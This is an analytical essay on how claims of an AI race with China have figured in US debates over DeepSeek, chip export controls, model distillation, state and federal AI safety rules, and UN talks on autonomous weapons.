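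A company's stated belief is more credible when acting on it costs the company money. Amodei wrote in February 2026 that Anthropic had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The figure is Anthropic's own, but a company that didn't believe its warnings about China would have had little reason to turn away paying customers unless it expected to win something larger in Washington. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms that month was also costly, but it shows conviction about weapons and surveillance, and someone who thought beating China mattered most might well have accepted the terms.

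Someone who sincerely warns about China should also be willing to say when a threat is smaller than feared. In May 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said that DeepSeek, the Chinese lab that had alarmed Washington that January, had been over-hyped and was not a threat. A company intent on raising alarm would be unlikely to say this. But Clark added that DeepSeek might become a closer competitor if it had unlimited computing power, so his remarks also supported the case for export controls.

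Another test is whether people change their story when their interests change. In 2017 Amodei warned that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen", and Triolo finds it telling that he now wants to win one. Amodei's defenders can answer that he first hoped to prevent a race and then had to decide what to do once it had begun. Choosing between these readings would require knowing whether he would give up the race if he could. Huang predicted a Chinese victory and backed away from the prediction within hours, which is harder to defend because no new evidence had appeared.

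Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026 and were due to continue their talks on advanced AI in Shenzhen in November. If the two governments agreed on limits that each could verify, companies that say they must move fast only because China will not stop would lose that reason. If some of them still lobbied against the limits, their lobbying would be better evidence of their motives than any contract is.

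## How did DeepSeek change the argument?

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company little known in the United States, released an AI model that nearly matched the best American ones and let anyone download it. Within weeks, American politicians and executives were citing it as a reason for less regulation, for both tighter and looser chip controls, and for bans on Chinese AI. The release was far stronger evidence than any spending estimate that Chinese companies were close behind. But it was weak evidence about the PLA, and most of the proposed policies did not follow from it.

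### What DeepSeek released

The hedge fund High-Flyer set up DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023. In December 2024 the company released V3, a general-purpose language model with 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. V3 uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it much cheaper to train and run. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) rated it comparable to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old, though weaker on factual questions in English. An outside comparison by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, gave similar results, with scores of 94.1 for V3 and 95.5 for GPT-4o.

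R1 followed on January 20, 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had shown the first well-known reasoning model, o1-preview, four months earlier without publishing its method, but DeepSeek published the method behind R1. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the researchers had V3 attempt each problem 16 times, then adjusted it to favour the attempts that scored above the group's average. The score depended only on a correct final answer and a tidy format. During training, the first version's accuracy on a 2024 American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of the field, describes the finished R1 as equal to OpenAI's o1 at reasoning.

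Both models are open-weight, so anyone can download their trained parameters and run them. DeepSeek also offered R1 through a free app, which quickly passed ChatGPT in American downloads, according to The News, a Pakistani newspaper. On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips.

### What the $5.6 million covered

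Much of the alarm came from the claim that DeepSeek had spent only $5.6 million. That figure was for V3, and the *Technical Report* shows how the researchers reached it:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

The $2 was an assumed rental price. The researchers stated that the total left out their earlier research and their experiments with designs and data. It also left out salaries and the price of buying chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at about $294,000, again for training alone.

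The number is probably accurate for what it covers. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so it needed about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a similar calculation to predict 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek would not have needed a large hidden stock of chips to train V3, whether or not it had one.

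News reports often compare the $5.6 million for V3 with the $50–100 million that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. But OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that it falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a model that cost $50–100 million in August 2022 would have cost $2–4 million by the end of 2024. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so its cost was roughly in line with the trend. Amodei had a commercial reason to play down a rival, but the GPT-4 estimates are not his. He also cited an unconfirmed report that DeepSeek owned 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. If so, the company as a whole was not especially cheap to run.

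### One event, four remedies

On January 27 President Trump told House Republicans that DeepSeek "should be a wake-up call for our industries", and added that cheaper AI was a good thing. The day before, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called DeepSeek's R1 model "AI's Sputnik moment". The comparison may be more apt than he intended, because Sputnik was a real achievement that also helped persuade Americans of a missile gap that did not exist.

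David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, used R1 to defend the president's decision to revoke the Biden administration's executive order on AI. Transformer reports that he said R1 showed the race was very competitive, and that the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". R1 cannot have been the reason for the decision, because Trump revoked the order on the day R1 came out. The order's main reporting rule also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. V3 took about a thirtieth of that, so the rule would not have applied to an American company that built it. China did regulate its companies, and since 2023 had required security assessments for many public chatbots, largely to control what they say about politics.

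Amodei argued instead that efficiency makes each chip more valuable, so companies will buy more of them, and that export controls had therefore become more important. His argument has some support from a 2024 interview in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money.

Paul Triolo, the consultant who opposes the controls, argued in The Cairo Review that V3 and R1 showed Chinese firms could build advanced models despite them. But DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with the 2022 rules and could legally sell to China until the government tightened them in October 2023. V3 is therefore poor evidence for his claim and shows little about the stricter controls that followed.

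Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted to separate the two countries' AI industries altogether. His bill of January 29 would have banned trade in AI technology with China in both directions. As drafted, it could have made downloading R1 a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. Congress did not pass it. Texas took a narrower step that week and banned DeepSeek from state government devices.

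| Remedy | Advocate | What would have to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Less regulation | Sacks | US rules had slowed American companies |
| Tighter chip controls | Amodei | More chips would have let DeepSeek catch up |
| Looser chip controls | Triolo | The controls cost America more than they cost China |
| Bans | Hawley | American use of Chinese AI was itself dangerous |

R1's test scores could not establish any of the claims in the last column. Each advocate had held much the same position before DeepSeek became famous.

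In April 2025 the House select committee on China argued that DeepSeek was itself a danger. According to CyberScoop, the committee endorsed claims that the company had trained on American models' answers without permission, evaded chip controls and sent detailed user data to China. American executives told the committee that DeepSeek employees had used aliases and international banking channels to buy dozens of accounts with US companies. The committee also cited DeepSeek's location in a state-backed development zone in Hangzhou, but this is weak evidence of state control because such zones exist to attract companies.

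The concern about user data was sounder, because DeepSeek's own privacy policy stated that it kept the data in China. China's foreign ministry had replied in February that Beijing never requires companies to collect or store data illegally, but this offers little reassurance because Chinese law obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work. The danger comes from using DeepSeek's app, however, and someone who runs a downloaded copy of R1 on their own computer need not send DeepSeek anything.

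### Does DeepSeek work for the PLA?

The PLA uses DeepSeek's models, but it is much less certain whether the company itself works for the PLA. In June 2025 a senior State Department official told Reuters that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence operations and would probably continue to. The official said the company was named more than 150 times in procurement records of the PLA and the Chinese defence industry. Reuters could not verify the records.

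Even if the count is right, it mostly supports the claim about use, because a contractor can download V3 and install it on a PLA server without telling DeepSeek. The official also said that DeepSeek had provided services to PLA research institutes, which would be cooperation, but showed no contract. DeepSeek has not publicly answered the military claim in any detail, and Beijing's best-known replies concern user data and copying.

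Chinese military researchers have also used models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic, Reuters reported in August 2026. Such use does not by itself show that a model's developer serves the PLA.

### Did Chinese companies copy American models?

Distillation, an ordinary technique, means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. DeepSeek used it to pass R1's skills to smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta. The dispute is about Chinese companies distilling American models in violation of the owners' terms. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to build competitors.

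In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests, often through resellers ("transfer stations") that hid where the requests came from. They called distillation the core of the companies' strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew. They also called the $5.6 million figure "misleading" because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek took from American models.

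The advisory is weakest on the models that caused the alarm in 2025. The agencies listed twelve American models that they said DeepSeek had distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. At least eight of these came out after R1's release in January 2025, so DeepSeek cannot have used them to train the original R1. Three of the eight (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) did not appear until August or September 2025, after the period the agencies gave. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, since DeepSeek kept updating both that year.

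Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, told Congress in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through the first highly publicised "distillation attack". He pointed out that DeepSeek itself had described using external data to improve R1. But distillation could not easily have supplied R1's reasoning, because OpenAI hid o1's full working from users. DeepSeek may still have used GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The published method explains R1's reasoning better, and researchers elsewhere have since got similar gains from it.

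It is hard to measure how much distillation explains in general. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1 per cent of its training text. That share understates their value, because distilled answers are most useful in the short final stage, when developers teach a model how to respond. For V3, that stage took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a university team that improved an Alibaba model with 10,750 examples built from about 5,000 answers by o1. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

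An American official told Reuters that Washington considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and design. All three had reasons to favour their own answer. The official's view is hard to reconcile with warnings that China will overtake America, because a developer that depends on copying its rivals' models needs those rivals to stay ahead. The university team similarly warned that too much distillation could leave Chinese developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

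China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. Its spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and accused Washington of a double standard (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The three agencies had already accepted that distillation is legitimate and were complaining about evasion and broken terms of use, which the ministry's reply does not address. The foreign ministry's spokesperson credited China's progress to self-reliance and openness, but said she had not read the reports, according to Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China* (2026). The charge of a double standard has some force, since OpenAI asked the White House in 2025 for more freedom to train on other people's copyrighted work.

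### How far behind are Chinese models now?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap between open-weight and proprietary models in days. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first publicly available proprietary model that scored at least as well on an index combining many tests, and counted the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
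|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | Meta, US | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | DeepSeek, China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot, China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (2026) | Moonshot, China | 64 |
| Ergo (2026) | Amazon, US | 175 |

By this measure R1 was further behind than an American open model had been six months earlier. Washington was shocked because a Chinese company had built R1, apparently for very little money.

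The gap also depends on the day someone measures it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind on December 3, only because 29 days had passed. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that when the model first appeared in October, another index scored it at 55, above the best models from OpenAI and Google and below only Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, at 58. A speaker could truthfully have called it the second-best model in the world that week.

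Other measures show a wider gap. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, estimates four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, so the private tests are probably the better guide. The same analysis finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1, which does not match Raschka's figures. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, and Chinese companies may too.

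All these estimates put America between two and ten months ahead. They contradict both the claim that China has won and the view, common before 2025, that Chinese companies were years behind.

### The House report of November 2026

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Their main examples were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used the models for customer service, coding and taking inventory.

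In the foreword to the report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the select committee on China, the chairmen wrote that "Beijing is using stolen intelligence to close the gap". They compared Chinese AI to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove equipment made by Huawei and its rival ZTE.

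The comparison with Huawei is only partly apt. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own computers has no connection to the developer, so Beijing could not switch the model off or listen in. Hidden flaws are a concern, and a model that others have adapted and renamed is harder to trace than a radio mast. But the chairmen estimated that replacing a model would take months, whereas removing Huawei's equipment has taken years.

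The chairmen's first recommendation, an American open-weight initiative, addresses their finding that American developers offer nothing as good at the price. Amazon released Ergo eleven days later, though it still trailed Kimi K3.1 Pro by about three months. The chairmen made eleven other recommendations, including a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work.

People in this debate often say that about 80 per cent of American AI start-ups use Chinese open models. The News attributes the figure to "some estimates". It appears to come from Martin Casado, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, who was speaking only of start-ups that use open models. He said those made up 20 to 30 per cent of the start-ups he saw, so 16 to 24 per cent of all the start-ups he saw would be using Chinese open models.

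### What a ranking can show about military strength

The indexes behind these rankings mostly test coding, mathematics, science and office work, so they are weak evidence about the small vision models that drones use to recognise targets. An open-weight release also gives the PLA no exclusive advantage, since American forces could download the same model.

Even where the best language models would help, as in sorting intelligence reports, a military benefits only from the models its units actually have. Those models trail the frontier by roughly the country's lag in development plus the time its military takes to adopt new models. Suppose Chinese developers trail American ones by three months and the PLA takes six months to put a model into use, while the Pentagon takes twelve. Chinese officers would then work with AI nine months behind the frontier and American officers with AI twelve months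 behind it. If the PLA instead took twelve months and the Pentagon six, the American advantage would be nine months, three times the gap between the two countries' developers.

Rankings are most informative about hacking, because a cyberattack is software and a capable model can write it. The House chairmen cite an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer may compete with Zhipu, but NIST, the US government's standards institute, also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model so far at hacking.

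The chairmen concluded that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in this field. Their evidence shows that a short lead offers little protection once a rival releases the capability for free, but it does not show that the lead has collapsed, since five months is not much less than six. They also describe break-ins at several large South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026, in which the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Because anyone can download both, the choice of tool does not show whether the attacker worked for the PLA, for a criminal gang or independently.

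## Has the China argument weakened AI safety rules?

Opponents of AI regulation have invoked China in most major US fights over it since 2024, but decision-makers have seldom given China as their reason. The clearest exception came in May 2026, when President Trump cited China in postponing an executive order, but he signed an order with the same central provision less than two weeks later. California, New York and Illinois have all passed safety laws despite warnings about China. The argument may have done more to discourage strict federal rules, though Congress has also failed for years to pass a general privacy law, a failure that has little to do with China.

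### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety protocols, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, paid for a website warning Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI", according to Transformer.

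In a letter to the bill's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time to burden American ones. Most of its objections were unrelated to China: vague wording, possible perjury charges, constitutional problems, and legal costs that big companies could pay more easily than start-ups. The firm also argued that developers could escape the bill by leaving California. If so, California might have lost jobs, but a company that moved to Texas would still have been American. The firm also mentioned the risk of losing developers to China, but any who went there would have faced censorship and a shortage of advanced chips.

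OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once in its letter opposing SB 1047, saying that federal rules would help America keep its advantage. Its main objection was that states should not regulate matters of national security, such as chemical and biological weapons. Two technology trade groups, SIIA and CTA (2024), told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill would weaken national security. Some people with defence experience disagreed. *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), a press release from Wiener's office, lists Jack Shanahan, a former director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, among the bill's supporters. Eight California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill, arguing that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" (Roll Call, 2024).

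Newsom (2024) did not mention China in his veto message. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether anyone was using a model for something risky. The first objection is a reason for broader rules, which Andreessen Horowitz did not want. Newsom also rejected OpenAI's main point, answering "I disagree" to those who thought California had no role in regulating AI's effects on national security.

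The China argument probably did not decide Newsom's veto. It would have been an easy justification for an unpopular decision, and he did not use it. But governors do not always give all their reasons, and Newsom was worried about harming innovation in a state that is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies.

### The federal campaign against state laws

By early 2025 the White House was making the argument. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation of the AI sector could kill a transformative industry". He also said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their militaries. Trump had revoked the Biden administration's AI order three weeks earlier, so Vance was defending a course already taken.

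In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, officials promised to remove regulatory barriers and to discourage states from regulating AI. Companies had asked for much the same in March. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Google's request for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and OpenAI's warning that state rules could "undermine" national security. In 2024 OpenAI had presented federal regulation as the alternative to SB 1047. In 2025 it proposed a "voluntary partnership" with the federal government instead, which suggests that it objected to more than states making the rules.

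In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Supporters warned that America would lose the race to China without the ban. Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to innovate, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". The California State Assembly's *Bipartisan Coalition Defends California's Role in Responsible AI Innovation* (2025) reports that more than 30 California legislators from both parties protested because they thought the ban threatened public safety and their state's sovereignty. In July the Senate removed the ban from the bill by 99 votes to 1. Leaders of both parties accepted the idea of a race with China, but it did not persuade senators to take this power from the states.

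In November 2025, Trump again called for a single federal AI standard, warning that China would easily catch up without one. Congress left the proposal out of the annual defence act. In December, he signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal those laws.

### Super PACs

In August 2025 OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Transformer reports that it has raised more than $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that "enable China to gain global AI superiority". Meta has set up two super PACs of its own, one to influence AI policy in California and the other to support candidates in state elections.

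Meta also funds the American Edge Project, which ran Facebook and television advertisements about the race with China. When Senator Bernie Sanders discussed international AI rules with two Chinese scientists in 2026, the project's chief executive, Doug Kelly, said that lawmakers who called for more regulation were "walking right into" a Chinese propaganda campaign. In that remark, Kelly attacked the motives and judgement of people who want regulation, but he did not address whether a given rule would slow American companies.

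Spending on this scale has had little visible effect on state AI safety laws so far. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one the month after Leading the Future launched, and New York and Illinois followed. The money could also deter legislators from proposing bills, which would leave little public trace.

### The order that Trump postponed

On May 21, 2026, Trump called off an executive order signing a few hours before it was due to take place. According to Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026), the order would have set up a voluntary framework for companies to share new models with the government before release. Officials feared that systems such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten national security by helping hackers.

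When Trump postponed signing an executive order on AI security, he told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he wanted nothing to get in the way of that lead, according to Associated Press' *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI* (2026). He thought the order "could have been a blocker", according to Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026). Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) cites some sources who said that several technology executives could not attend. Their absence might explain the delay, but it does not explain why Trump criticised the text.

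This is the best evidence that the China argument can delay a safety measure, but the delay was short. In early June, Trump signed an order that created a voluntary review of advanced models' national security risks (Williams 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order*). It asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess a model before release (Cameron 2026, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*). Trump may have won changes to the details, but the voluntary review stayed in the order.

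A later plan, a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory body for the leading AI companies, stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In August, Hess (2026) reported in *US still pinning down AI approach* that the White House was also considering a ban on Chinese open models, over protests from Nvidia and other companies. Officials were thus considering much stricter rules for Chinese models than for the American ones they hesitated to supervise. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry in September, and that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

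### The Pentagon and Anthropic

It is harder to establish what part concerns about China played in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. The most visible link to foreign competition is Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy, which refers to a race.

Competition with China could explain why the Pentagon wanted no limits on autonomous weapons, since the PLA might build them. It hardly explains the demand about surveillance, because watching Americans would do little to stop a Chinese fleet. The two sides also disagreed about whether a supplier may limit what the military does with its product, a dispute they could have had even if China had no AI.

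### Rules that passed or advanced anyway

On September 29, 2025, exactly a year after his veto, Newsom signed a second bill by Wiener, SB 53. OpenAI had again raised China when Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, told Newsom that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would benefit if inconsistent standards burdened their American competitors. He wanted California to treat a company as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already said it would sign the European code, so it evidently did not think every safety rule would let China win.

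In his signing message, quoted by GovTech, Newsom said SB 53 would help the state protect "public safety, cybersecurity and national security". The announcement by the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), does not mention China and presents the law as filling a gap left by the federal government.

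The trade publication The Paypers and the law firm Morrison Foerster describe the New York and Illinois laws. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in Transformer, covers the proposals in Congress.

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |
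| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Federal order of June 2026 | Voluntary government access before release | Signed |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside AI companies | Discussion draft |

SB 53 is weaker than SB 1047 because it relies on disclosure and does not require outside audits. But Illinois has since required audits, one of the things Andreessen Horowitz objected to in 2024. The two federal proposals in the table, and a third by Representative Lori Trahan, would let the government block dangerous models without overriding stronger state laws. So the China argument has not stopped people in Washington from proposing such rules, though only one Republican has backed the SAFE AI Act.

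The administration also acted more forcefully than its voluntary order required. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and allowed them back on July 1. An October analysis in Lawfare called the overall result a licensing system in practice. The administration would not have kept an American company's best models off the market for almost three weeks if it believed any delay would help China.

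### Abiri's case against deregulation

Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, gives the fullest answer to the China argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He describes a doctrine he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", which holds that each month of extra speed is worth more to national security than removing any risk through oversight. He argues that the doctrine depends on the premises that a lead will last, that regulation is burdensome, and that racing increases security on balance.

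His reasoning can be put as an inequality. Let *d* be the months of lead that a rule costs, *v* the security value of each month, *r* the amount by which the rule reduces the chance of a disaster, and *L* the loss if the disaster happens. Dropping the rule makes the country safer only if:

*d* × *v* > *r* × *L*

Suppose each month of lead is worth 10 units, and a rule cuts the chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 units of harm by two percentage points, a benefit of 20. The rule is worth having if it shortens the lead by one month, a loss of 10, but not if it shortens it by three, a loss of 30. Abiri tries to show that the number of months lost (*d*) and the value of each month (*v*) are small, and that the reduction in risk times the harm (*r* × *L*) is large.

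On the first premise, Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index. In a popular ranking by users, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. The lead shrank even though America had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri says this is because costs fall quickly, developers publish many of their models, and researchers take what they know from one employer to another.

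On the second, Abiri argues that good rules can speed up innovation. Britain's financial regulator let companies test new products under supervision, which cut the time they needed for authorisation by 40 per cent. After Congress reformed drug approval in 1992, American regulators' median review time eventually fell from 26.6 months to 9.9. He concedes that bad rules can be expensive. By his account, the Dodd-Frank Act, which tightened bank regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, raised banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year and hit small banks hardest.

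On the third point, Abiri separates the dangers by when they arise. Cheap AI already helps people produce propaganda and cyberattacks. Within a few years it may help non-experts make biological weapons, and later systems might escape human control. Abiri argues that only regulation can supply the necessary safeguards, such as labels on synthetic media, screening of DNA orders, and tests before release. Nobody can recall a dangerous model once a developer has published it.

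### The best replies

Abiri's evidence shows that America's lead is short, but a short lead can last. Nearly two years after DeepSeek's R1 seemed to close the gap, estimates for late 2026 still range from about two to ten months. Some of the narrowing came from the tests themselves. On one popular exam the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024, but scores must converge as models on both sides approach full marks.

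Even a lead of a few months could be valuable. A company with the best model for finding software flaws can help others repair them before a rival has a similar model. If AI also speeds up AI research, a small lead might grow. Abiri accepts that deregulation might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, but he doubts that it would. The software example partly supports him, because defenders benefit only if they get the model before attackers do. The June order's period of government access before release could help defenders get it first.

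Compliance costs are a stronger objection for start-ups than for the companies competing with China. SB 53's main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. If complying cost such a company $5 million a year, it would spend less than 1 per cent of its revenue on compliance. Andreessen Horowitz made a more persuasive objection to SB 1047, which it feared would cover start-ups that modified a large model. Companies also have a fair complaint about having to follow many different state laws, but that is a reason to have a single federal law rather than no law at all.

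Delay is the more serious drawback, and Abiri's comparison with medicine does not support his argument. A drug review of 9.9 months is fast compared with one of 26.6, but a 9.9-month review of an AI model could use up America's whole lead. Even 30 days is about a quarter of a four-month lead. However, a company waiting to release one model can keep working on the next, and the Pentagon could use the first in the meantime. If Chinese developers learn by distilling American models, a later release would also slow them down.

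He gives too little evidence for his third premise. He shows that the dangers are plausible but does not measure how much any American rule would reduce them. Such a rule would not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese model, as someone apparently did before the 2026 attacks on South Korean banks. It could still delay the spread of the most dangerous abilities, which usually appear first in American models.

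### What China's own rules show

China also regulates AI, and both sides of the debate over American safety rules can cite its example. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public there have had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and uphold "core socialist values". Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for about six months while regulators assessed it. Chinese models still closed most of the measured gap with American ones over the following year and a half, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that even modest safety rules would make the United States lose the race.

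Supporters of deregulation can answer that Beijing loosened its rules to compete. Officials dropped a licensing requirement from the 2023 draft, and Reuters judged the final version "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Zhang argues that lenient regulation may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025, so the process was not stopping many companies.

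In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri first presents Beijing as cutting back restraints to win the AI race, then calls the idea of an unregulated Chinese industry largely a myth. Both can be true, because Chinese officials made it easier to launch products while keeping strict control over political content. But censorship is a poor substitute for the tests American safety advocates want, because a model that refuses to discuss Tiananmen Square can still help someone build a weapon. The 2023 rules also apply only to products for the public, so they do not limit what the PLA can use.

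## How has China figured in the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations?

American diplomats at the United Nations seldom cite China when they oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. They argue that the existing laws of war are sufficient and that autonomy can make attacks more precise. The argument that China would cheat on a treaty comes mainly from Washington, where the NSCAI made it in 2021. In November 2026 the United States opposed a binding treaty and Russia blocked negotiations on one, while press accounts listed China among the countries willing to negotiate.

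### How one country can stop a treaty

The talks take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers through separate protocols. Its 128 parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014. They decide by consensus rather than by vote, so any single country can block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains.

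The rule applies to procedure as well as to treaties. A party can object to the agenda, an observer's request to speak or a single verb in the final report, and Russia objected to all three in November 2026.

A protocol adopted by consensus binds only the governments that later accept it. The United States could therefore let others negotiate one and then decline to join. It would still face pressure from allies that did join, which is one reason to block a treaty during negotiations.

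Governments frustrated with the consensus rule can negotiate elsewhere. Some did so to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, China and Russia joined neither treaty.

### The NSCAI's three reasons

The commissioners advised against a global ban because countries had not agreed on what an autonomous weapon was, nobody could reliably verify compliance, and Russia and China would probably not keep their word.

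The first reason is now much weaker. In *Characteristics of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2017), the United States proposed describing the weapons' characteristics instead of negotiating a definition, and the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts eventually did so. The group's December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (2025), describes a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. The experts agreed on a final version in September 2026. But the description doesn't settle which weapons to ban. The Phalanx guns that defend American warships can detect and shoot down missiles on their own, and few governments want to outlaw them.

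The commission's best argument is that limits on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A software update could turn a drone that needs human permission to attack into one that does not, and inspectors would find it hard to tell which version a country would use in a war. Governments have agreed to unverifiable limits before, including the CCW's 1995 ban on blinding lasers, but they have not always kept to them. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which also has no inspections.

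The commissioners did not apply this objection consistently. They wanted Russia and China to promise that only humans would authorise the use of nuclear weapons, even though nobody could verify that promise either. The best defence of their position is that America would give up nothing by making the nuclear promise, since it meant to keep humans in charge whatever its rivals did.

That defence suggests a way to judge the third reason, too. Let *q* be the probability that China complies, *B* the benefit to the United States if it does, and *K* the cost to the United States of obeying the rule itself. If everything else is equal, joining is worthwhile when:

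*q* × *B* > *K*

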